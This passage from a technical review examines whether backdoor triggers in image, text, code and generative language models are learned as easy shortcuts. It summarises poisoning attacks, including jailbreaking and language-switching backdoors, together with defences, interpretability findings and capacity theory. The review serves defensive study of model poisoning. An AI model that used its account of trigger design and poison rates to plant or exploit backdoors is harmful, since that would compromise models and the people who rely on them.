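Zhu, Wang and colleagues doubted that defences of this kind would carry over to image networks trained from random weights. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, images with a BadNets trigger occupy a fairly separate region of the feature space, but in a randomly initialized network they are mixed in with clean images. Their decoy is a small convolutional branch that connects the input to the final classifier, in parallel with the main network. When they averaged the two outputs, the branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network during the first few epochs, under all five attacks tested.

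They explain this through the gradient, which for each branch is a product of four factors:

weight in the average × error signal × classifier weights × sensitivity of the branch's features to its parameters

Before training, the error signals of the shallow branch and the main network had almost the same size and direction. Poisoned images all contain a similar pattern, so their gradients add up across a batch, while the gradients of varied clean images partly cancel. This helps both fit the trigger, but the shallow branch should be more sensitive to a simple pattern, and it contains an attention layer that amplifies informative parts of the image. Once the branch begins to fit the trigger, its share of the error signal grows. On poisoned images, its error signal grew to more than 20 times the main network's for BadNets and more than 1,000 times for two clean-label attacks. On clean images,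 the ratio stayed near 1.

The claim about sensitivity is inferred from simplicity bias, not proved, and the experiment tracked the error signals but not the sensitivity. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also note that the effect is temporary, because without further measures the main network eventually learns the trigger too.

The full defence therefore adds a weighting rule and four loss terms to the branch. The rule gives more influence to whichever branch is less certain about an image, so that the main network can recover clean knowledge that the decoy picked up early. The loss terms push the branches towards different features and different predictions, and keep the decoy learning in the direction it has already taken. After training, the defender deletes the decoy. On a ResNet-18, the defence reduced the average ASR of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 94.5% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell from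 94.5% to 93.4%.

The branch achieves little alone. In an ablation on a smaller network, the average ASR over five attacks was 90.8% without the four extra terms and 0.5% with them. The weighting rule may have contributed to the 90.8%, because it sends images that the decoy classifies confidently back to the main network, including poisoned ones. Even so, adding a branch that could easily learn the trigger did not stop the rest of the network from learning it. The preference for easy cues determines which branch learns the trigger first, and the extra terms maintain the separation.

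Varying the decoy's size shows more directly how easy different triggers are to learn. For BadNets, decoys with one, two or three convolutional blocks worked equally well. When the trigger was a slight warping of the image, the ASR was 81.7% with one block, 1.3% with two and 80.4% with three. The pattern was similar for the trigger that varies from image to image. One block was apparently too weak to capture these triggers. Three blocks could capture the varying trigger, but the decoy became so certain that the weighting rule sent the poisoned images back to the main network. Some effective triggers are therefore not easy for every shallow network, and the defence's success against them depends on choosing the right decoy size. In a pretrained vision transformer with 12 blocks, a one-block decoy reduced the ASR of a BadNets attack from 97.3% to 2.7%. This agrees with the evidence that ease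 depends on the starting weights.

The varying trigger that had defeated anti-backdoor learning on a ResNet-18 had a final attack success rate of 0.8% with the right decoy. The earlier failure was probably due more to anti-backdoor learning than to the trigger.

### Skip connections and the strongest feature

In network design, "shortcut" has a second meaning. A skip connection, also called a shortcut, adds a layer's input directly to its output:

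z_i = f(z_{i−1}) + γ z_{i−1}

where γ is normally 1. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, suspected that these connections help networks learn triggers. If so, weakening them during training should weaken the backdoor, but a small γ made almost no difference to the ASR. Backdoors also work in networks that have no skip connections at all.

Lowering γ in a trained network had more effect, and in certain layers the ASR fell faster than clean accuracy. Removing one such connection from a network trained on traffic signs reduced the ASR of BadNets from 95.4% to 0.7%, with clean accuracy still at 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 the ASR fell to zero, but clean accuracy was only 14.3%. Fine-tuning with a tenth of the clean data brought accuracy back to 89.1% and kept the ASR at 0.3%. Yang and colleagues have found a route by which the trigger's signal travels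 through some trained networks. This does not explain why the networks learned the trigger, although the word "shortcut" is used for both.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples with it. To find the trigger, they estimate how much each training image affects the output on every other image, and they approximate the result of training on any subset of the data as the sum of the effects of the images in it. They then search for the groups of images that reinforce one another most. The defender deletes the images that appear in these groups most often, usually a tenth of the data, and retrains.

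The eight attacks had reduced accuracy on triggered images to between 10.7% and 75.6%. After the deletion it was between 83.1% and 85.1%, close to the accuracy on clean images, which fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The deletion worked against both clean-label and dirty-label attacks. It succeeded, although deleting the isolated 1% had failed in anti-backdoor learning, because it left too few poisoned images for the network to learn the rule. The method uses no information about when the network learns the trigger or how deep a network must be to detect it. Its success therefore supports the idea that poisoned images share a single influential feature, but not that the feature is easy.

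### Several triggers at once

Many defences assume a single link between a trigger and a target class, and try to find and break it. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on networks with ten kinds of trigger. The triggers coexisted, with an average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 of 98.5% when they all led to the same label and 86% to 88% when the labels varied.

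The four detection methods tested performed well when the triggers shared a target but far worse when the targets varied, and in the second case none could identify the targets. The best of four removal methods, which prunes suspicious neurons, reduced the average attack success rate to 9.7% with a shared target. With varied targets, the rate was still 67.5% in one arrangement and 79.1% in another. After ordinary fine-tuning, it was at least 70% in every case.

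Li, He and colleagues conclude that several triggers break the "shortcut assumption" behind most defences. Their result contradicts only the assumption that there is one shortcut leading to one target label. Under the shortcut account, networks prefer easy cues, but they aren't limited to a single cue. In the experiments on simplicity bias, one simple feature could crowd out the others because it was present in every example and explained nearly all the labels. Here, each trigger explains the wrong labels only on its own images, so a network that has learned one can still reduce its training error by learning another.

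The number of triggers also seems to matter less than the variety of targets. The pruning method coped fairly well with ten triggers and one target, and the denoised product of experts coped with a mixture of three triggers. Several shortcuts therefore do not always defeat a defence that assumes an easy trigger.

Varied targets are a more serious problem for the strong form of the account, in which the trigger forces one label whatever else the input contains. In one arrangement, the label depended on the object's true class, as in the BadNets variant that turned each digit into the next one up. This rule is harder to learn than a fixed link between trigger and label. With 1% of the images poisoned in total, the average attack success rate was 38.4%, compared with 82.9% for a shared target. We would expect that gap if networks prefer easy cues. But when 10% of the images were poisoned, even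 the harder rule reached 88.0%.

All eight defences in these tests examine or repair a network after training. The tests leave out decoys and anti-backdoor learning, although the paper's introduction lists anti-backdoor learning as a defence that fails. A decoy does not need triggers to share a target, because it can absorb any rule that a shallow model can learn. It should therefore work against triggers that lead to different fixed labels, but work poorly when the label depends on the object, since a model too shallow to recognize the object could not learn that rule.

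## Whether the account holds for text models

Defences that assume the trigger is easy to learn have worked on BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-2, so at least part of the shortcut account carries over from images to text. Two differences between text and images could still limit the account. A trigger in text can be a property of the whole passage, such as its style, which has no fixed location. And a model that writes text produces a behaviour instead of choosing a label, so it is less clear which core feature the trigger overrides.

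### Words that go with a label

Much of the work on natural shortcuts in text concerns associations between single words and labels. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, measured these with local mutual information (LMI). For a word w and a label y,

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is the number of times the word occurs in examples with that label, as a share of all the words in the training set. The ratio compares how common the label is when the word is present with how common it is overall. With three equally common labels, a word that makes up 1% of the text and goes with "contradiction" half the time has an LMI of 0.0020, while a word that is a hundred times rarer but always goes with "contradiction" has an LMI of only 0.00011. The score therefore combines predictivity with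 frequency but leaves out availability, because nothing in the formula depends on the model.

The words with the highest LMI are mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation. Du and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 25.3% of the training examples, the word that contributed most to the model's answer was among the top 5% of words by LMI. However, function words make up much of English text, and the researchers give no baseline for how often a high-LMI word would be the top contributor by chance.

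Their backdoor experiment is more direct. They put an uncommon form of the double quotation mark at the start of the second sentence in 10% of the "entailment" examples, and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the result. They then added the mark to every pair in a difficult test set. The model labeled every pair "entailment", so it got all the contradictions and neutral pairs wrong. On ordinary validation data its accuracy was 81.96%, compared with 82.37% for a model trained without the mark.

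This was a clean-label attack, because every marked training example really was an entailment. If the three labels are equally common, the mark appeared in about 3% of the training set. A similar attack on CIFAR-10 mostly failed. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* attributes that failure to how well a network can already recognize the objects without the trigger. Judging entailment is much harder for DistilBERT, which got only 73% of the difficult test set right without the mark, so the mark was more useful for predicting the label. The training procedure may also have helped, because during the first epoch only the classifier on top of DistilBERT could change, and it had to rely on features that pretraining had already made accessible.

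The quotation mark is probably the clearest case in text of a trigger overriding the core features because of how the model weighs the two. No training example paired the trigger with core features that indicated a different label.

Du and colleagues then tried a remedy for natural shortcuts that requires no knowledge of the trigger. It begins with an ordinary model, the teacher, and gives each training example a score b between 0 and 1 for how much the teacher seems to rely on a shortcut there. It then flattens the teacher's probabilities σ:

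s_j = σ_j^(1−b) / Σ_k σ_k^(1−b)

A score of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 1 makes them all equal. With a score of 0.5, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% become about 83%, 8% and 8%. A second model then learns mostly from these softened probabilities, so it is less likely to become confident because of a shortcut. On test pairs with the quotation mark, this model correctly classified 30.45% of the contradictions and 17.53% of the neutral pairs, up from zero. The remedy evidently affects planted shortcuts as well as natural ones, but the trigger still determined most of the answers.

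### Words, sentences, syntax and style

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* counts only a few studies that treat poisoning as a spurious correlation. One that does so for text is *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* by He, Xu and colleagues (2023). They score each feature a of the training text by how far its labels depart from the average:

z = ( p̂(y | a) − p(y) ) / √( p(y)(1 − p(y)) / n )

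Here n is the number of examples that contain the feature, and p̂(y | a) is the share of them with label y. In a set of 67,349 film reviews, half of them negative, a word that appears in 1% of the reviews has a z-score of about 26 if all the reviews containing it are negative, and about 5 if 60% of them are. Before any model is trained, the defence discards every training example that contains a feature with an extreme score.

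He et al. tested three kinds of trigger: a few rare words, an inserted sentence, and a paraphrase into a particular sentence structure. They poisoned 20% of the training data in each case. The results below are for BERT on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The filter in the last two columns checked only single words.

| Trigger | ASR | Same test, model trained on clean data | Poisoned examples the filter missed | Clean examples it discarded |
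|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Sentence structure | 99.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The last row is surprising because the filter cannot represent sentence structure, yet it found nearly all the examples with a structural trigger. It could do so because the paraphrasing had also changed the vocabulary. For example, a template that opens every sentence with a subordinate clause will use words like "if" and "when" unusually often. The filter did less well on other data. It missed a quarter of the poisoned examples with a structural trigger in a set of news stories, and in the film reviews it discarded 26.5% of the clean examples.

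These results show that a structural trigger leaves traces in single words, but not that the model relies on those traces, because discarding an example removes the structure along with the words. Some indirect evidence suggests that the words matter. The later review by Du and colleagues describes language models that were pretrained on sentences with the words in random order and still did well on many tasks after fine-tuning. Such models must get much of their performance from information about which words occur together.

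The structural trigger also worked with less poisoned data. With 1% of the data poisoned, its ASR was 87.1% on QNLI and 75.6% on film reviews. He et al. do not report results for inserted words at these lower rates, so we cannot tell which kind of trigger needs fewer poisoned examples.

They did not test style triggers either, because they could not reproduce a published style attack. The best evidence on style comes from the honeypot defence, in which small classifiers on the lowest layers of RoBERTa recognized a biblical style almost perfectly.

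### What availability means for a style

In images, Hermann and colleagues could make a cue more available by enlarging the object that carried it. A style already covers the whole text, but no single word reliably indicates it. A model can still detect the style by adding up weak evidence from many words and comparing the total with a threshold. Suppose a biblical style makes each of ten word choices twice as likely as in ordinary prose, independently of one another. A passage that contains all ten is then about 1,000 times as likely in that style. Shah and colleagues defined a feature as maximally simple if one threshold separates the classes, so style is a simple feature by their definition.

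Natural shortcuts in text can be just as diffuse. The review by Du and colleagues lists not only single words but also the style of a text, the position of an answer in a passage, and the overlap in wording between two texts. A model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words uses a cue that neither sentence contains by itself.

A trigger's availability in text seems to depend less on how much of the text it occupies than on how directly the model already represents it. A result from He and colleagues supports this. Their combined filter for words and sentence structure left about 100 of the 20,000 poisoned examples in QNLI. After training on the same filtered data, BERT had an ASR of 19.1% and RoBERTa had an ASR of 60.3%. The larger versions of both models had slightly lower rates, so size alone does not explain RoBERTa's higher rate. Pretraining may have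 given RoBERTa features that make sentence structure easier to pick up.

People can also misjudge what is simple for a model, since a rule that is short to state in English may not be easy for a network to learn. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of trainable weights attached to a larger model. The trigger was a reference to a numbered section of a particular internet standard. The researchers expected the adapter to learn a general pattern, in which any technical authority followed by a section number would work, because that seemed more compact than memorizing eight specific tokens. They tested 42 variants in ten categories and found that the backdoor generalized more narrowly, at the level of tokens.

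### Natural backdoors in models of code

If text models learn triggers because they tend to learn easy cues, some triggers should arise without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* looks for such triggers in models that process computer code. The researchers fine-tuned three models on clean data for up to four tasks, such as finding defects and summarizing what a function does. They also used larger models without fine-tuning them. In 44 combinations of model, task and wrong output, they searched for a variable or function name that would make the model produce that output.

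Some variable names acted as triggers even though nobody had planted them. Such names turned up for every task, but their success rates varied widely. In defect detection, renaming a variable made UniXcoder switch to the target label for 62% to 74% of samples, depending on the label. For CodeT5, the figures were 3% and 10%. In summarization and repair, most of these triggers succeeded less than 10% of the time. Two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, averaged 5.4% and 7.1% on summarization. Planted triggers worked nearly every time in defect detection.

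The high figures for UniXcoder come from defect detection, a task with two possible labels on which its accuracy was only 65.6%. The trigger therefore had a weak core feature to override.

To argue that these backdoors are shortcuts, the researchers first measured how strongly each token in the training data was associated with the target. They called a token biased if its association was more than three standard deviations above the average. Each trigger they examined contained at least one biased token. They then removed tokens from the triggers one at a time. For searches containing the word "file", one trigger was a made-up name that included "filename". With the full trigger, the altered code appeared on average 31.0% of the way down the search results. Removing "filename" dropped it to 40.9%, while removing other tokens usually made little difference.

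However, bias alone did not make tokens effective triggers. The five most biased tokens did only slightly better than five random ones. The search had found combinations of tokens that work together, and nothing suggests that those combinations occur in the training data.

The biased tokens are probably not all spurious, either. Code with a variable called "filename" probably has something to do with files, so someone searching for "file" may well want to see it. In the summarization task, the trigger that turned "read" into "write" contained the word "write" three times. The names in a function are legitimate evidence of what it does, though they can mislead. These tokens are more like the tennis ball that makes an image classifier answer "tennis ball" than like a meaningless patch.

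The researchers also retrained one model with different batch sizes, learning rates, optimizers and other settings. The natural triggers still had an attack success rate (ASR) of around 40%, and the researchers conclude that the training procedure matters little compared with the data. This result doesn't count against simplicity bias, because every version still used gradient-based training on the same data.

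Natural and planted triggers also affect a model's internal representations differently. In CodeBERT, a planted trigger hardly changed the representation of the code in the first seven layers. From layer 8 onwards it changed the representation a lot, and the triggered samples formed a separate cluster. Natural triggers caused a gradual shift that ended up about a third as large, and their samples stayed mixed with the clean ones. Image classifiers showed a similar difference. It seems that training on mislabelled examples makes the model develop a separate pathway for a planted trigger, while a natural trigger has to work through features the model uses anyway.

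### What a trigger overrides in a generative model

A generative language model predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from the text so far. During training, the correct answer is the token that comes next in the document. To plant a language-switching backdoor, an attacker adds training documents that begin in English, contain a certain phrase and then continue in French.

When a trigger phrase makes a model switch languages, it overrides the language of the preceding text, which normally predicts the language of the next word very well. In a jailbreaking backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, the overridden feature is the harmfulness of the request. Most backdoors have a similar candidate for the overridden feature.

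It is harder to say in what sense the trigger is spurious, because French does follow it in the poisoned documents, and nothing else in the English text predicts the switch. The instruction "translate this into French" also makes a model switch to French, and nobody calls that a shortcut. Developers want the model to follow the instruction and not the trigger, but the training loss contains no information about what developers want.

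In some backdoors, the trigger does not override a core feature. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) includes a "password-locked" model that refuses ordinary requests unless the prompt contains a password, so the trigger restores normal behaviour.

Writers on text backdoors use the language of both shortcuts and conditional behavior. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes traditional text backdoors as "shortcut mappings" and applies the idea most literally to attacks that make a model answer without its usual step-by-step reasoning. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) instead treats language switching as an example of "conditional behavior".

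A backdoored model does one thing normally and another when the trigger is present, which can be called "conditional behaviour". Calling the trigger a "shortcut" also implies that it was easier to learn than some other feature that would have fitted the data. For a planted generative backdoor there is usually no such feature, and the only alternative is to memorize the poisoned documents. The same was true of dirty-label attacks on images, where the network had to learn an exception. "Conditional behaviour" is therefore the safer description, and the claim that the model learned the trigger because it was easy needs separate evidence.

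### Inside a language-switching backdoor

Several recent studies examine Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the triggers use parts of the model that already handle language. The researchers used a three-step method called activation patching to study attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

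1. Run the model on English text followed by a fake Latin phrase, and record the log probability of the first token of a French continuation.
2. Repeat the run, but replace one head's output with its average output on prompts that contain the real trigger.
3. Measure how much the log probability rises. A large rise means that the head carries information about the trigger.

To find the heads that normally encode language, they used the same method with French context in place of the trigger. They then took the top ten heads from each test and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43, meaning that three to six heads appeared on both lists. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

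Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over existing language components rather than forming new circuits. The overlap between the heads that score well in their two tests is far too large to be chance, but the design makes some overlap likely. Both tests measure the probability of a French token, so any head that helps to produce French will score well in both, regardless of how the model recognized the trigger. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the models to predict but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest this is because French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

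A follow-up on the 8-billion-parameter model traced the French trigger from input to output. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, scored each run by its logit difference (LD), the model's average raw score for a set of French tokens minus that for a set of English ones. They scrambled the trigger with noise, restored one component at a time to its original state, and calculated

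recovery = (LD restored − LD scrambled) / (LD original − LD scrambled)

In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. In the final layer, a feed-forward block turns the signal into a preference for French words. Restoring that block alone recovers about 62% of the difference lost to scrambling. For example, if the difference was 5.5 originally and −0.9 after scrambling, restoring the block would bring it back to about 3.1.

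Between these stages the signal does not look like French. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's activations whether a text was French or English. In most of the middle and later layers, the classifiers labelled triggered prompts as English, although corrupting the last position in any layer removed the backdoor's effect. The trigger therefore joins the ordinary route to French only near the end, which qualifies the idea that it takes over the model's language components. (The classifiers learned from just 30 pairs of sentences, so the causal tests are the stronger evidence.)

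The trigger phrase also mostly worked when its three words were reordered. It worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Only a complete reversal reduced the rate much, to 69.8%. When the pieces of the words were shuffled, however, only 12% of prompts favoured French. The model seems to detect the presence of three particular words, which is simpler than detecting a sequence. The adapter's backdoor similarly depended on particular tokens.

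Antoun and colleagues separated detecting a trigger from acting on it. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features responded almost exclusively to triggered prompts. Deleting most of those in attention or feed-forward outputs did little to stop the model from switching to French. Features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, had more effect. Amplifying one of them in the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model made the model continue in French on up to 95% of prompts with no trigger.

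The results depended on the type of autoencoder and on the language. A second type of autoencoder found equally good detectors, but amplifying their features produced French on only 2% of prompts. The German trigger was as easy to detect as the French one, but the best German feature induced German on only 7% of prompts when the autoencoder had trained on the models' ordinary data mixture. German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. A trigger can therefore be easy to detect even when the behaviour attached to it is hard to induce.

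### What different backdoors share

Different kinds of triggers appear to cause similar internal changes if they lead to the same behaviour. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of jailbreaking backdoors with triggers based on words, style or sentence structure. They averaged the change each trigger caused in a layer's activations, then compared the directions of these average changes by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity varied in the lower layers, but from the middle layers onwards it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

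One would expect this if the earlier layers recognize the trigger and the later ones carry out the behaviour. But the researchers acknowledge that the models produced similar text in both cases, which alone might make the later activations similar.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that backdoors can share features even when they cause different behaviours, including jailbreaking, refusing harmless requests and misjudging sentiment. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored version and looked for the features that differed most. Five features recurred in at least two of three backdoors, and the researchers then tested those five on other backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the attack success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of a backdoor giving dangerous advice for certain countries by 79%. Amplifying another produced the wrong sentiment on 89%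 of clean prompts. The effects were weaker on a backdoor made by editing the model's weights directly.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the features encode a switch between modes of behaviour, though they say the exact role is still unclear. A detector based on one jailbreaking backdoor carried over only moderately well to the rest, so a common switch, if there is one, is only part of what these backdoors do. The detector's score for separating triggered from clean prompts was between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

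Removing backdoors provides a different kind of evidence. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models: two that switched the language, two that changed the sentiment, two that changed the text to upper or lower case, and two that produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and tested whether the other triggers still worked. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Further training on clean text alone had no such effect.

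The fixed sentences were the exception, surviving the removal of the other kinds of backdoor almost intact in all the models. Bouger and colleagues suggest this is because a fixed sentence is a particular string rather than a general way of behaving. The fixed sentences are also the closest of the eight to a classifier's backdoor, in which a trigger leads to one constant output. "Shortcut mapping" may describe them better than it describes a switch to French, which still requires the model to continue the text sensibly.

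### Reuse and ease of learning

None of this mechanistic work measures how easily the models learned their backdoors. Reusing existing components could well make learning easier, since training would only have to connect the trigger to something the model can already do. The weak German results fit that idea. But the studies examine models only after training, and the same heads could be shared whether the model needed a hundred poisoned documents or a million to learn the trigger.

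The experiment by Bouger and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of the trigger from that of the behaviour. All their new triggers were sequences of three unusual words, each present in 1% of the training examples, so the triggers were about equally predictive and probably about equally available. But the backdoors differed in how they responded to attempts to remove them, and some models failed to learn some of them. How readily a generative model acquires a backdoor must therefore depend on the behaviour as well as the trigger, and the shortcut account deals only with the trigger.

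An easy cue does not guarantee a backdoor either. The training data of another model family, Apertus, contained 50 conversations, each repeated twice, in which a trigger led to a reply in German. In preliminary tests, Antoun and colleagues could not get the released models to respond reliably to the trigger, and they suspect there were too few examples.

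## What capacity means and what theory predicts

Researchers use "capacity" for at least five quantities, so whether a smaller model is safer from backdoors depends partly on what "smaller" means.

| Measure | What it counts | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | All the adjustable numbers in the network | Train a smaller network |
| Depth and width | Layers, and units per layer | Remove layers or units |
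| Trainable parameters or rank | The numbers that fine-tuning can change | Freeze most of the weights |
| Weight norm | The length of the vector of all weights | Penalize or cap large weights |
| Reachable functions | What a given training procedure can arrive at | Stop training earlier |

Even the first two can differ. *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021) compares fully connected networks that have the same number of parameters but different depths. Before training, the deeper networks computed more complex functions on average. Networks with fewer than three layers were too simple to fit the CIFAR-10 training data perfectly.

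The number of trainable parameters matters mostly in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a product BA that is added to it, where B has r columns and A has r rows. If W is 768 by 768 and the rank r is 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many as W contains, but the model is no smaller.

The last measure comes from Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They distinguish the functions that a network could express with some setting of its parameters from its effective capacity, which depends on the training procedure as well:

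effective capacity of 𝒜 = { h : h ∈ 𝒜(D) for some data set D }

𝒜 is the whole learning algorithm, including the network, the optimizer and the number of passes through the data. 𝒜(D) is the set of functions it can reach when trained on D.

*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) shows that this measure can change while the parameter count stays the same. The paper trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with true labels and with random ones. The number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy was close to a + b/n, where n is the number of images. The value of a was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random labels, and b was about 75,000 for both. For all 50,000 images, that gives about 12 passes with true labels and 36 with random ones. If training had stopped after 20 passes, the network would have fitted the true labels but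 not the random ones.

### Two opposed predictions

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) took up the BadNets paper's idea that backdoors use spare capacity. They found neurons that responded to the trigger but were inactive on clean inputs. But they also built an attack in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, so a backdoor does not need its own neurons.

If a backdoor is an exception stored in capacity the main task doesn't use, a small enough model should fail to learn it. As the model shrinks, the ASR should fall before clean accuracy does. If the trigger is instead an easy cue that the model learns in preference to harder ones, a smaller model should still learn it, because detecting a square takes less capacity than recognizing a bird. Clean accuracy should then fall first.

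How much the predictions differ depends on how much capacity the exception takes. In Attri and Guth's experiments, networks of many widths could fit the true labels, but random labels required wider networks as the data set grew. Memorizing 500 mislabelled images one at a time should similarly take a lot of capacity, but a single rule about a square covers all 500 and might take very little.

### Memorization capacity

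*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formally defines spare capacity and proves when an attack is possible. The paper assumes two labels, +1 and −1, neither of them very rare. The learner chooses from a fixed class H of classifiers, one of which, h\*, is assumed to label every real input correctly. It uses empirical risk minimization, meaning it picks a classifier in H with the fewest errors on the training set.

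A patch function adds a trigger to an input. It is fully consistent if the trigger never changes the correct label, that is, if h\*(patch(x)) = h\*(x) for every x. (The theorems require this only for real inputs, and allow exceptions with probability zero.) The attacker chooses a patch function, a target label t and a number m. The attacker then takes m random inputs whose correct label is not t, adds the trigger, labels them t and puts them in the training set.

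The attack succeeds if two conditions hold. First, some classifier in H fits all the clean and poisoned examples. Second, for any number of clean examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner picks a classifier that assigns the label t to at least a fraction 1 − ε of new triggered inputs from the other class.

Memorization capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k that H can label at will without making mistakes on real data. For every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, there has to be a classifier ĥ in H such that

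ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ

Pr[ ĥ(x) = h\*(x) ] = 1 for a random real input x

Manoj and Blum call the sets irrelevant because real inputs fall in them with probability zero. For a backdoor, the set consists of everything the trigger produces from real inputs of the class under attack.

In an older sense, used in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018), memorization capacity is the largest N for which a network can fit any labels on any N inputs. This counts everything a network can memorize, while Manoj and Blum count only what it can memorize in addition to the task. Their measure is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how many points a class can label in every possible way.

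Their first main theorem is that an attack exists whenever the memorization capacity for the allowed triggers is at least 1. Some classifier then fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so the learner also ends up with one that makes no training errors. With enough examples of both kinds, such a classifier will usually label new clean inputs correctly and give new triggered inputs the target label. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once.

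The second theorem is that no attack can succeed if the capacity is zero. If one did, triggered inputs would have to have probability zero among real inputs, because otherwise mislabelling them would reduce clean accuracy. But then H would contain one classifier that gives them the target label and another, h\*, that gives them the correct one, so the capacity would be at least 1.

This proof excludes only attacks that the attacker can make as accurate as they like. It does not rule out a backdoor that lowers clean accuracy slightly. If inputs that look triggered made up 0.1% of real data, for example, a backdoored classifier would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of clean accuracy, which few people would notice.

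In the first theorem, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs is of the order of

m ≈ (VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

The number of clean examples does not appear in this result, so in this framework the attack's success depends on how many examples the attacker poisons, not on their share of the training set. If 500 are enough in a set of 50,000, they are also enough in a set of 5 million, where they make up 0.01%.

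The required number can still be very large, as *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) observes about earlier bounds. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a linear classifier on these images has a VC dimension of 3,072. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the expression, which omits a constant factor, gives about 61,500, more than the whole training set. In practice, about 75 images were enough to backdoor a neural network on CIFAR-10.

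### A two-coordinate example

Suppose that every real input has the form (x₁, 0), where x₁ lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. The correct label is the sign of x₁. The trigger adds (0, τ), which changes only the second coordinate, and the target label is +1. Consider the rule

label = sign(x₁ + c·x₂)

On real inputs x₂ is zero, so the rule is correct for any c. On a triggered input, the rule computes the sign of x₁ + cτ. The most negative x₁ is −2, so once cτ exceeds 2, the trigger makes the rule classify every negative input as positive.

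A trigger of size 1 therefore needs a weight c above 2, while a trigger of size 10 needs only a weight above 0.2. The memorization capacity is 1 because c is the only number in the rule that real data do not constrain. Removing the second coordinate reduces the capacity to zero and makes the attack impossible, because the remaining rule, sign(x₁), cannot respond to the trigger. This rule is still correct on every real input.

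The share of poisoned data does not matter in this example. Suppose the negative inputs are spread evenly between −2 and −1, and the learner picks a value of c barely large enough to fit the poisoned examples. Any new negative input closer to zero than the most negative poisoned one will be flipped too. With m poisoned examples, the expected ASR is m/(m + 1), or 90% for 9 examples and 99% for 99. Clean examples do not constrain c because their second coordinate is zero.

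Unlike removing a coordinate, limiting the weight norm can block small triggers without changing the number of parameters, as Manoj and Blum prove. Suppose the classifier has weights w₁ and w₂ and must give every training example a margin of at least 1. The real inputs closest to zero then require w₁ ≥ 1. The triggered input (−2, τ) requires −2w₁ + τw₂ ≥ 1, so w₂ must be at least 3/τ. If the norm of the weights cannot exceed 2, then w₂ cannot exceed about 1.73, so no classifier within this limit can fit a trigger smaller than about 1.73.

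Reducing capacity by capping the weight norm blocks some triggers, but networks can still learn larger ones. The cap therefore favours amplified cues, which are easy to learn and which Hermann and colleagues found that networks prefer.

### What can be fitted and what training prefers

Memorization capacity determines whether a hypothesis class contains a backdoored classifier that fits the data, but not whether gradient descent will find that classifier rather than another that fits equally well.

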